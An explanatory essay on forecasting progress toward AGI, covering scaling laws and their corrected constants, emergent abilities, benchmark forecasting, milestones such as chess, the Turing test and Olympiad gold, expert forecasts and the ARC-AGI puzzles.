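$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

A loss of 1.94 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about as much computing power, but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Although that is only 0.05 higher, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, over seven points more than Gopher.

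DeepMind's constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. They became suspicious partly because DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify the narrow margins of error it reported. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $a = 0.3478$ and $b = 0.3658$.

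| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss ($E$) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla's loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla's distance from the lowest possible loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Loss with ten times the parameters and ten times the text | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The correction supports DeepMind's main advice, since the new constants give an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used. The two versions also give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla. But they differ by more than a third on how much further that loss could fall, and the published version predicts that a model with 100 times the computing power would have a loss slightly below the corrected minimum. How far the loss can fall depends on its minimum, which researchers had to estimate, as they did the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication.

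### No known loss for AGI

Even an exact value of $E$ would not show when a model had reached AGI. A model with that loss would predict text as well as possible, which people can't do, so a system might match human abilities long before its loss fell to $E$. Or it might reach a very low loss and still be unable to learn anything new after training. Lawson's criterion gives the triple product needed for fusion ignition, but no theory gives the loss needed for AGI.

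One attempt to find such a number is based on how much text an ideal judge would need to tell a model's writing from a person's. Each token of human text gives the judge, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the gap between the model's loss and $E$. For Chinchilla, the judge would typically reach odds of 100 to 1 after about 19 tokens with the published constants, or 29 with the corrected ones. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens to reach those odds, the gap would have to fall below 0.0005. If a model could write expert reports of that length that even an ideal judge could hardly distinguish from real ones, it could presumably do much of the experts' work. A loss that low might therefore be enough for AGI, at least for work done in writing, but this gives no reason to think that a model has to reach it.

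### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A smooth fall in loss would be a poor guide to AGI if the abilities that matter appear unpredictably. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It concluded that researchers cannot predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring can create the jump. Suppose a calculation has 50 steps and a single mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, reaches the right answer with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 95% per step it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. Marking each step would show the error rate falling steadily from 10% to 1%, but marking only final answers shows almost no success and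 then a leap.

The same arithmetic underlies the argument that an AGI with ten components would show little ability until it was nearly complete. In the calculation, however, partial progress is easy to measure because the examiner knows the steps. Schaeffer's reply therefore shows only that a flat score is weak evidence against improvement, and it is of little help with AGI, where nobody can list the steps.

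The leap also remains real for anyone who needs the right answer, since a payroll program that gets 45 of 50 steps right is useless. It is still hard to forecast. A team that expects 98% accuracy per step will predict success on 36% of attempts at a 50-step task, but if the model turns out to be 99% accurate, it will succeed on about 60%.

Some jumps remain under finer scoring. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which certain improvements remained "stubbornly emergent". Zhengxiao Du and colleagues have proposed that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a threshold. That would link the jumps to loss, but researchers would still have to find each threshold, probably by training a model that crosses it.

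The choice of measure also affects predictability in other kinds of AI. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, published in October 2026, trained agents to play two video games and found that a rating based on comparisons between agents was much more predictable than their average score.

### Forecasting test scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho also examined how often loss predicts test scores in practice. They plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks that other researchers had given to models of different sizes. The scores followed a simple, predictable curve on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the others, they rose and then fell, jumped, got worse as loss improved, or showed no clear pattern.

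Small changes in the experiment could alter the result. On a set of common-sense questions, one group's models improved and then got worse, while another group's improved steadily. Measuring loss on different text could also reverse which training data seemed better. The 39% applies to one type of curve and one collection of experiments, and Lourie, Hu and Cho expected that better methods might improve on it.

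Some newer methods have had some success in predicting benchmark scores. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted accuracy directly from computing power, without using loss. They fitted curves to small training runs on twelve benchmarks, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power. Their average error was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.

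These forecasts are accurate enough to help plan a training run, but they extend only to models trained with 6.7 times more computing power, while each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their curves only to models that scored at least five points better than chance. This is statistically sensible, but it means the method works only after models have begun to succeed at a task. In 2020, nobody could have used it to forecast when AI would prove new theorems, because there were no partial successes to extrapolate.

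Loss is more dependable for comparing models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, build on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. This holds even for abilities that are hard to predict, so loss can show that two models are equally capable without showing what either can do. The condition about data is important, because *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an earlier case in which models with nearly identical losses performed very differently.

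### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Pretraining loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

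Reinforcement learning follows rough laws of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described the share of problems a model solves with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling that share approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power needed for half the possible gain, and $s$ sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of a training run on mathematics problems closely predicted the second half. The full run took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip).

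However, the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Doing one part of the calculation with more precise numbers raised it from 52% to 61%, so a model that has stopped improving may only need a better recipe. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also found that researchers cannot reliably identify the ceiling until a run has almost reached it. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), extrapolating to as much as twice the computing power worked well in mathematics but was less reliable in coding and planning.

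*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that models with lower pretraining loss also performed better after reinforcement learning, and that the relationship became more consistent as reinforcement learning continued. Pretraining loss is therefore useful for forecasting how models will rank after the same further training, but not how much a new kind of training will improve them.

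A model can also improve by writing out more reasoning before it answers. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compared this method with reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's published charts. Using 100 times more computing power on each answer typically raised a model's score from about 20% to 80% on tests such as the AIME. For the same gain, the computing power used for reinforcement learning had to increase about 10,000 times. Ord argued that companies could manage such an increase only because they had started from so little, and that the gains requiring little computing power were nearly over.

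Longer answers also help only up to a point. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two models with 32 billion parameters did best on the AIME with about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and did worse with more. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that extra computing power kept helping for longer on harder tests. The models in both studies were far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their limits are weak evidence of where the limits are now. All these curves also predict scores on particular tests, which can saturate.

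### The acceleration of 2026

Ord also wrote that progress from pretraining had stalled. A year later, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times faster, by 0.156 a year. Progress from pretraining had indeed been slow when Ord wrote, but it sped up within months. The Chinchilla formula could not have predicted this, because it gives the loss for a particular model size and amount of text, not how quickly companies will increase either one or when researchers will find a better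 way to train.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI identified the connection between 0.76 and mathematics only afterwards, and the difference between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much ability can vary at a single loss. A value of 0.76 on OpenAI's code also cannot be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, which came from different text.

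Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt loss as a shared measure, agree on limits, and not cross each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls loss a good candidate for one such measure. Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic, responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica explains that companies could respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, or use the wait to find better training methods.

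They would also have to agree on the test text. A company that trained its models on more code would look better on a test made of code, and the experiments that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined show that changing the test text can reverse a ranking.

At the 2026 rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. Pachocki's forecast could therefore be one of the first claims outsiders can check that link a particular loss to future abilities, as long as someone writes down beforehand which abilities would count as transformative.

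## Chess, the Turing test and the Mathematical Olympiad as milestones

Since the 1950s, researchers have named abilities that they would take as signs of general intelligence in a machine, and machines now have many of them. Computers have beaten the world chess champion, passed for human in conversation and reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. None of these events established how close AGI was, for reasons that differ from case to case.

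### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took almost forty years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997.

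Deep Blue won mainly by searching. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means considering about 1.8 billion positions. Looking twelve moves ahead means considering more than three billion billion. Deep Blue's custom-built chips could examine about 200 million positions a second, and a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning let it skip most positions. Once it had found one reply that refuted a move, it could ignore the other replies. If the program tries the best moves first, pruning cuts the twelve-move search to under four billion positions, which would take Deep Blue less than 20 seconds. At the end of each line of play, Deep Blue scored the position on some 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. It then worked backwards, assuming each side would always choose its best move.

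The inference from chess to general intelligence relied on how people play chess. Nobody is born with a specialized ability for chess, so a person who plays well must be using memory, planning and an ability to learn that also help with other things. A machine that can search fast enough needs very little of these abilities. Newell, Shaw and Simon had considered that someone might find a trick of this kind, which would be to human chess what the wheel is to the leg, but they saw none in sight.

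How a machine reaches a milestone can therefore matter more than whether it does. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess by playing against itself. The same method mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, which made AlphaZero's success better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's victory. On the other hand, *AGI is not a milestone* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) points out that a language model with internet access could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine.

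Joanna Bryson notes in Scientific American that many narrow projects, including those that taught computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence. But Kasparov's defeat did not show which parts of Deep Blue would be useful elsewhere.

### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. This test seems harder to pass with a single trick, because the interrogator can ask about anything. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the human after five minutes.

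The organisers of a 2014 event treated Turing's prediction as a pass mark and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to forgive its odd English and ignorance.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025), Jones and Bergen ran a much more careful version of the test. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose which one was human. In some rounds the language model also had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and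 uses slang.

If interrogators could not tell the witnesses apart, they would pick the machine half the time. The table shows how often they picked it in 1,023 games, and in a later experiment with 396 games of 15 minutes each.

| Machine witness | Picked as human, 5 minutes | Picked as human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
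| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators could recognise a weak machine and were not simply guessing. Yet they judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human almost three times in four.

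*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is premature to claim a machine has passed the test. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often when a machine plays as when a man pretends to be a woman. The paper argues that he never set a time limit and that his standard was not 50%. The researchers ran both games without a time limit. Interrogators identified the woman correctly in 16 of 37 games but spotted the computer in 36 of 37, taking about 14 minutes on average.

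The computer clearly failed, but it was GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and it had been instructed to answer in formal language. In Jones and Bergen's results, GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4-Turbo, also failed badly without a persona. The two studies are therefore compatible, since newer models with a good persona pass, at least for 15 minutes, while older or poorly prompted ones fail. An untimed game against a current model would better test whether the time limit matters.

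It is less clear what passing the Turing test shows. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but in Jones and Bergen's games, 61% of conversations included small talk and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for their choice. They were more often right when they picked a witness as the human for not knowing something, since an AI system would probably have known it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than raw brainpower.

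This makes the Turing test a strange measure of progress toward AGI. Once a machine's knowledge exceeds a person's, further improvement makes the machine easier to detect unless its answers conceal that knowledge. GPT-4.5's score doubled with a persona prompt, although its abilities had not changed. Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. That is a good argument that the models have considerable social skill, but not that they could learn a new job or run a project for a month.

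### Olympiad gold

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best school students from more than a hundred countries have two sessions of four and a half hours to write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their models had solved five of the six within the time limits, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Olympiad officials marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. A year earlier, Google's systems had finished one point short of gold, but people had first translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and some solutions had taken days.

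More than three years before this result, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the probability that an AI system would be able to win gold by 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly and Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely, but they had trouble finding near-term events on which their predictions differed.

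Suppose an onlooker had trusted the two men equally. If their probabilities were exactly 8% and 16%, the gold medal should have raised the onlooker's trust in Yudkowsky's view from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.16}{0.5 \times 0.16 + 0.5 \times 0.08} \approx 67\%$$

That change is modest for such a striking event because both men had thought it unlikely, and a milestone can help distinguish between two theories only as far as they disagree about it. Other forecasters did no better. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, experts gave Olympiad gold by 2025 an average probability of 8.6%, while "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, gave it 2.3%.

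### The Navier–Stokes problem

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and students can solve them in hours. Neither was true of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow, and mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems and offered a million dollars for the solution to each.

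OpenAI published a solution on 8 September 2026. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and a computer has checked the proof. The proof shows that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force, which the official problem statement allows. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies this. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that a flow can blow up even without an outside force.

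The Olympiad had some predictive validity. The Navier–Stokes proof came fourteen months after the gold medals, and the Riemann hypothesis and the exponent of matrix multiplication followed within three more months. Few human medallists ever solve a problem of that importance, so their careers would have been a poor guide to how quickly machines would do it.

These results are also better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's was. OpenAI described its Olympiad entry as a general-purpose reasoning model, and models of this type also write programs, summarise contracts and discuss novels. But computers can check proofs, which suits reinforcement learning and exposes bad ideas quickly, even when 10,000 agents are pursuing them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks that can be checked like this and open-ended ones.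 When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

Ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation, however. TinyFish's *The Gold Medal and the Clock* contrasts two results from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026: the same class of model that won Olympiad gold read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. Checking a clock reading is even easier than checking a proof. Developers had probably given this simple visual task much less attention, and nobody could have discovered the weakness from the models' results in mathematics.

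### Choosing milestones for forecasting

A milestone is useful for forecasting if people can agree on whether it has happened and it marks something that matters. It should also test the relevant ability directly, not through a proxy that is valid only for people. It should have no degenerate solutions, which satisfy the milestone's wording but not its purpose.

Chess was a perfectly clear milestone, but skill at chess worked as a stand-in for general intelligence only in people. The chatbot Eugene Goostman met the criterion of the Turing test without the intelligence the test was meant to detect. Similarly, Racter, a program whose book of stories and aphorisms came out in 1984, would have met the milestone "a computer writes a published book", although the publisher wanted the book mainly because a computer had written it. Olympiad gold is a better milestone because the problems are new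 every year and the proofs must be complete. The Navier–Stokes problem was an even better test of mathematical research because solving it was itself mathematical research.

Milestones based on useful work avoid most proxy tasks, but AI changes which work is available. Suppose the milestone is to complete half of the jobs on a freelance website. AI will take over the easiest jobs first, clients will stop advertising them, and the remaining jobs will be harder than the ones the forecaster had in mind. AI could therefore improve substantially without completing a larger share of the advertised jobs.

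Counting milestones can overstate progress. A model trained on enormous amounts of text may pass exams in law, medicine and a dozen school subjects within the same month, and these fourteen milestones may reflect only one advance.

### Metaculus's definitions of AGI

The forecasting website Metaculus tries to prevent cheap solutions by requiring one system to reach several milestones. Its stricter question about AGI has four main parts:

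| Requirement | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio | Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted 15 minutes and used only text |
| Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from the instructions | No robot is widely recognised as having done it |
| Score at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam and 90% on average | Leading models have reached the average |
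| Solve 90% of interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Developers have largely stopped reporting this benchmark |

No system is known to have met all four requirements. The exam requirement is also flawed, because researchers who checked MMLU in 2024 found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled. A model that had memorised the faulty answers would therefore reach the 75% mark, which an excellent virologist might miss.

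Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which has become outdated in other ways. One criterion refers to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition that ended in 2019. A chatbot had to fool half of the judges to win the medal, so GPT-5's 59% might have been enough. Another criterion requires a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from a system trained on fewer than ten SAT papers. Models now learn from much of the internet, which contains far more than ten, so they can have the ability and still break the rule. The remaining criteria are passing a test of working out what pronouns refer to and exploring the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

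A third Metaculus question, on "human-machine intelligence parity", uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Kapoor and Narayanan object that such definitions encourage developers to build systems that beat the test without being useful.

Between 2020 and early 2025, the typical forecast for the stricter question fell from about fifty years away to less than ten. Forecasters learned a great deal about language models in that time. But the date also depends on when AI can assemble a model Ferrari, so someone could believe that AI will soon do most office work and still forecast a later date for this question.

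### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers provide a larger set of forecasts to check. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). The table gives the year by which the median respondent thought each milestone had an even chance of being reached.

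| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds* | 2019 | Late: people went on beating the best programs |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Late: robots could fold clothes in 2025, but slowly |
| Write a high school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | 2050 | About 25 years early |
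| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, including choosing what to prove | About 2060 | Partly reached in 2026, mostly on problems that people had chosen |

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam. The best human entrant had scored 90.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too pessimistic about writing and mathematics and too optimistic about folding shirts. This fits Moravec's paradox, which Scientific American describes as the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. The researchers knew of the paradox, but they still seem to have judged difficulty partly by how hard the tasks are for people.

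Some forecasts were too early and others too late, so moving every date forward or back would not correct such forecasts. Forecasts of the final goal also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

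### OpenAI's stages and dated goals

OpenAI has its own sequence of milestones, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024. The company had shown its staff five stages on the way to AGI:

1. Chatbots that can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners that solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
3. Agents that can act on a user's behalf for days.
4. Innovators that come up with new ideas.
5. Organisations, meaning AI that can do all the work of one.

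OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and said it was close to the second. On a plain reading, its 2026 mathematical results belong to the fourth. But the sequence has no pass mark for any stage, and it is based on the assumption that systems reach the stages in order. AI systems were proving famous theorems while still failing at many jobs that a capable agent should be able to do.

OpenAI has set dates for its goals of automating its own research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern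 as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours its researchers worked. In June, the agents had still done less than the researchers. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. People still set the priorities and judged the results. These figures show that researchers rely heavily on agents, but they measure effort and spending, which could rise without more discoveries. OpenAI itself does not expect research as a whole to speed up in proportion to these figures.

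Newer results make the goal look less complete. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex programming tasks that involved inference (running a trained model). This does not contradict the September announcement, because a system that fails more than half of the shorter tasks can still complete some that take days. But an employer would expect a human intern to be more dependable, and OpenAI's definition includes no minimum success rate.

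The same gap could make the 2028 goal hard to judge. A stricter version would state in advance which research problems the system must work on, how often it must succeed and who outside OpenAI will assess the results.

### Is AGI itself a milestone?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even a perfect test for AGI would be of little use, because nothing in particular happens when a system becomes an AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and the weapon changed the world almost immediately. They don't expect AGI to be unmistakable or to have such immediate effects.

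Their main reason is that businesses need time to make use of an invention. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy because people had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise companies. An AI system with all the skills of a medical researcher still could not do the job unless society let it run experiments on patients. They argue similarly that a system's power depends on what people allow it to do, however capable it is, so they see no level of capability at which humanity must lose control.

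They also think each type of AGI definition fails. Economic definitions depend on how widely people have adopted AI, so nobody can apply them to a new system in a laboratory. Definitions based on humanlike understanding depend on internal processes that are hard to observe, and definitions based on test scores are subject to Goodhart's law. If they are right, businesses and governments have no reason to do anything differently when a company announces that it has built AGI.

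The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan starts from an exception they allow. They write that if AI systems could improve AI research without limit, the effects might include "some discontinuities", and they want early warning of this. A system that could do the work of a leading AI laboratory would therefore be a milestone by their own definition, because governments would have good reason to act on the news. They answer that definitions of AGI do not capture this ability, and that either AGI or this ability could come without the other. This is a strong argument for tracking automated research separately, but in making it they concede that some thresholds matter.

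The claim that adoption takes decades is more doubtful if the technology is AGI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan imagines company bosses leaving most big decisions to AI, and argues that such systems would be AGI or very close to it. When factories switched from steam to electricity, people had to work out how to rearrange the machines. An AGI could plan much of its own introduction, write the software and train the staff. But it could not make a clinical trial finish sooner than the patients' bodies allow, or pass the law that permits the trial.

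How suddenly AGI would change the world therefore depends on how much of the usual delay comes from mental work and how much from waiting for permission, trust or physical processes. In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still expected human and organisational change to determine the pace, but they called AI transformative and made progress toward self-improving AI the first topic on their research agenda.

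## ARC-AGI: puzzles meant to test learning itself

Deep Blue played chess at a superhuman level but could not learn a second game. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a way to test for the ability to learn new skills. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had.

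Suppose two people become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand. The first learned more efficiently, unless that person had already played a nearly identical game for years. A fair test of learning therefore uses tasks that are new to everyone, allows little practice, and requires no knowledge that only some test-takers have.

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, applies these conditions to puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the test-taker must work out from a few examples. The puzzles rely on core knowledge, psychologists' term for what people understand from early childhood, such as basic geometry and the idea that the world contains separate objects. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that nobody can memorise the answers because every puzzle is different,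 and that a few examples are too little data for statistical pattern-matching.

### A puzzle in words

A simple puzzle might have three examples, each with an input grid and an output grid. In the first, a blue bar three cells long lies above a green bar five cells long, and the output keeps only the green bar. In the second, a red bar of two cells lies above a yellow bar of six, and only the yellow bar remains. Both examples fit the rule "keep the longest bar", but they also fit "keep the lowest bar". In the third, a long orange bar lies above a short blue one and the orange bar remains, which fits only the first rule. The test grid has three bars, four, seven and two cells long. Most people would keep the bar of seven, although no example had three bars.

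To solve this puzzle, a person has to see touching cells of one colour as a single object, compare the objects' lengths, and get every cell of the answer right. The largest grids have 900 cells, each of which can be any of ten colours, so there are 10⁹⁰⁰ possible answers and guessing is hopeless.

### ARC-AGI-1: four slow years, then o3

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written operations until it found one that reproduced the examples. Over the next four years, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score only reached about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Language models on their own scored much lower, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024.

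In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, which now runs the tests and the contests. The best entry that year reached 55.5% using test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before answering. On 20 December, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough" by OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before it answers. It scored 75.7% when it worked through each puzzle six times, and 87.5% when it did so 1,024 times.

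The higher score cost an estimated $4,500 per puzzle, compared with about $5 to pay a person. Within a year, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than $12 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it meant that o3's training had covered the puzzle format, though not the test puzzles themselves.

### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 91%

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. People averaged about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The o3 model that OpenAI released to the public that April scored about 3%, while the average person scored 60% (both figures are from *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum).

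The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. Contest entries must be open source and run without internet access, which excludes the big commercial models. Those models were already scoring higher. ARC Prize measured 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% at $30 per puzzle for a system that repeatedly checked and refined a model's answers.

A year later, contest entries scored much higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In that entry, several copies of an open language model write and test programs that turn input grids into output grids, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. Frieder fit a model with 176 billion parameters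 onto four modest chips, and credits the score to many design choices rather than any single one.

It is unclear how much of this progress reflects better learning. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, hardly any puzzle of this type is really new to the model. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, ARC Prize believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not developers intended it. The report's evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers and no mention of ARC-AGI. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

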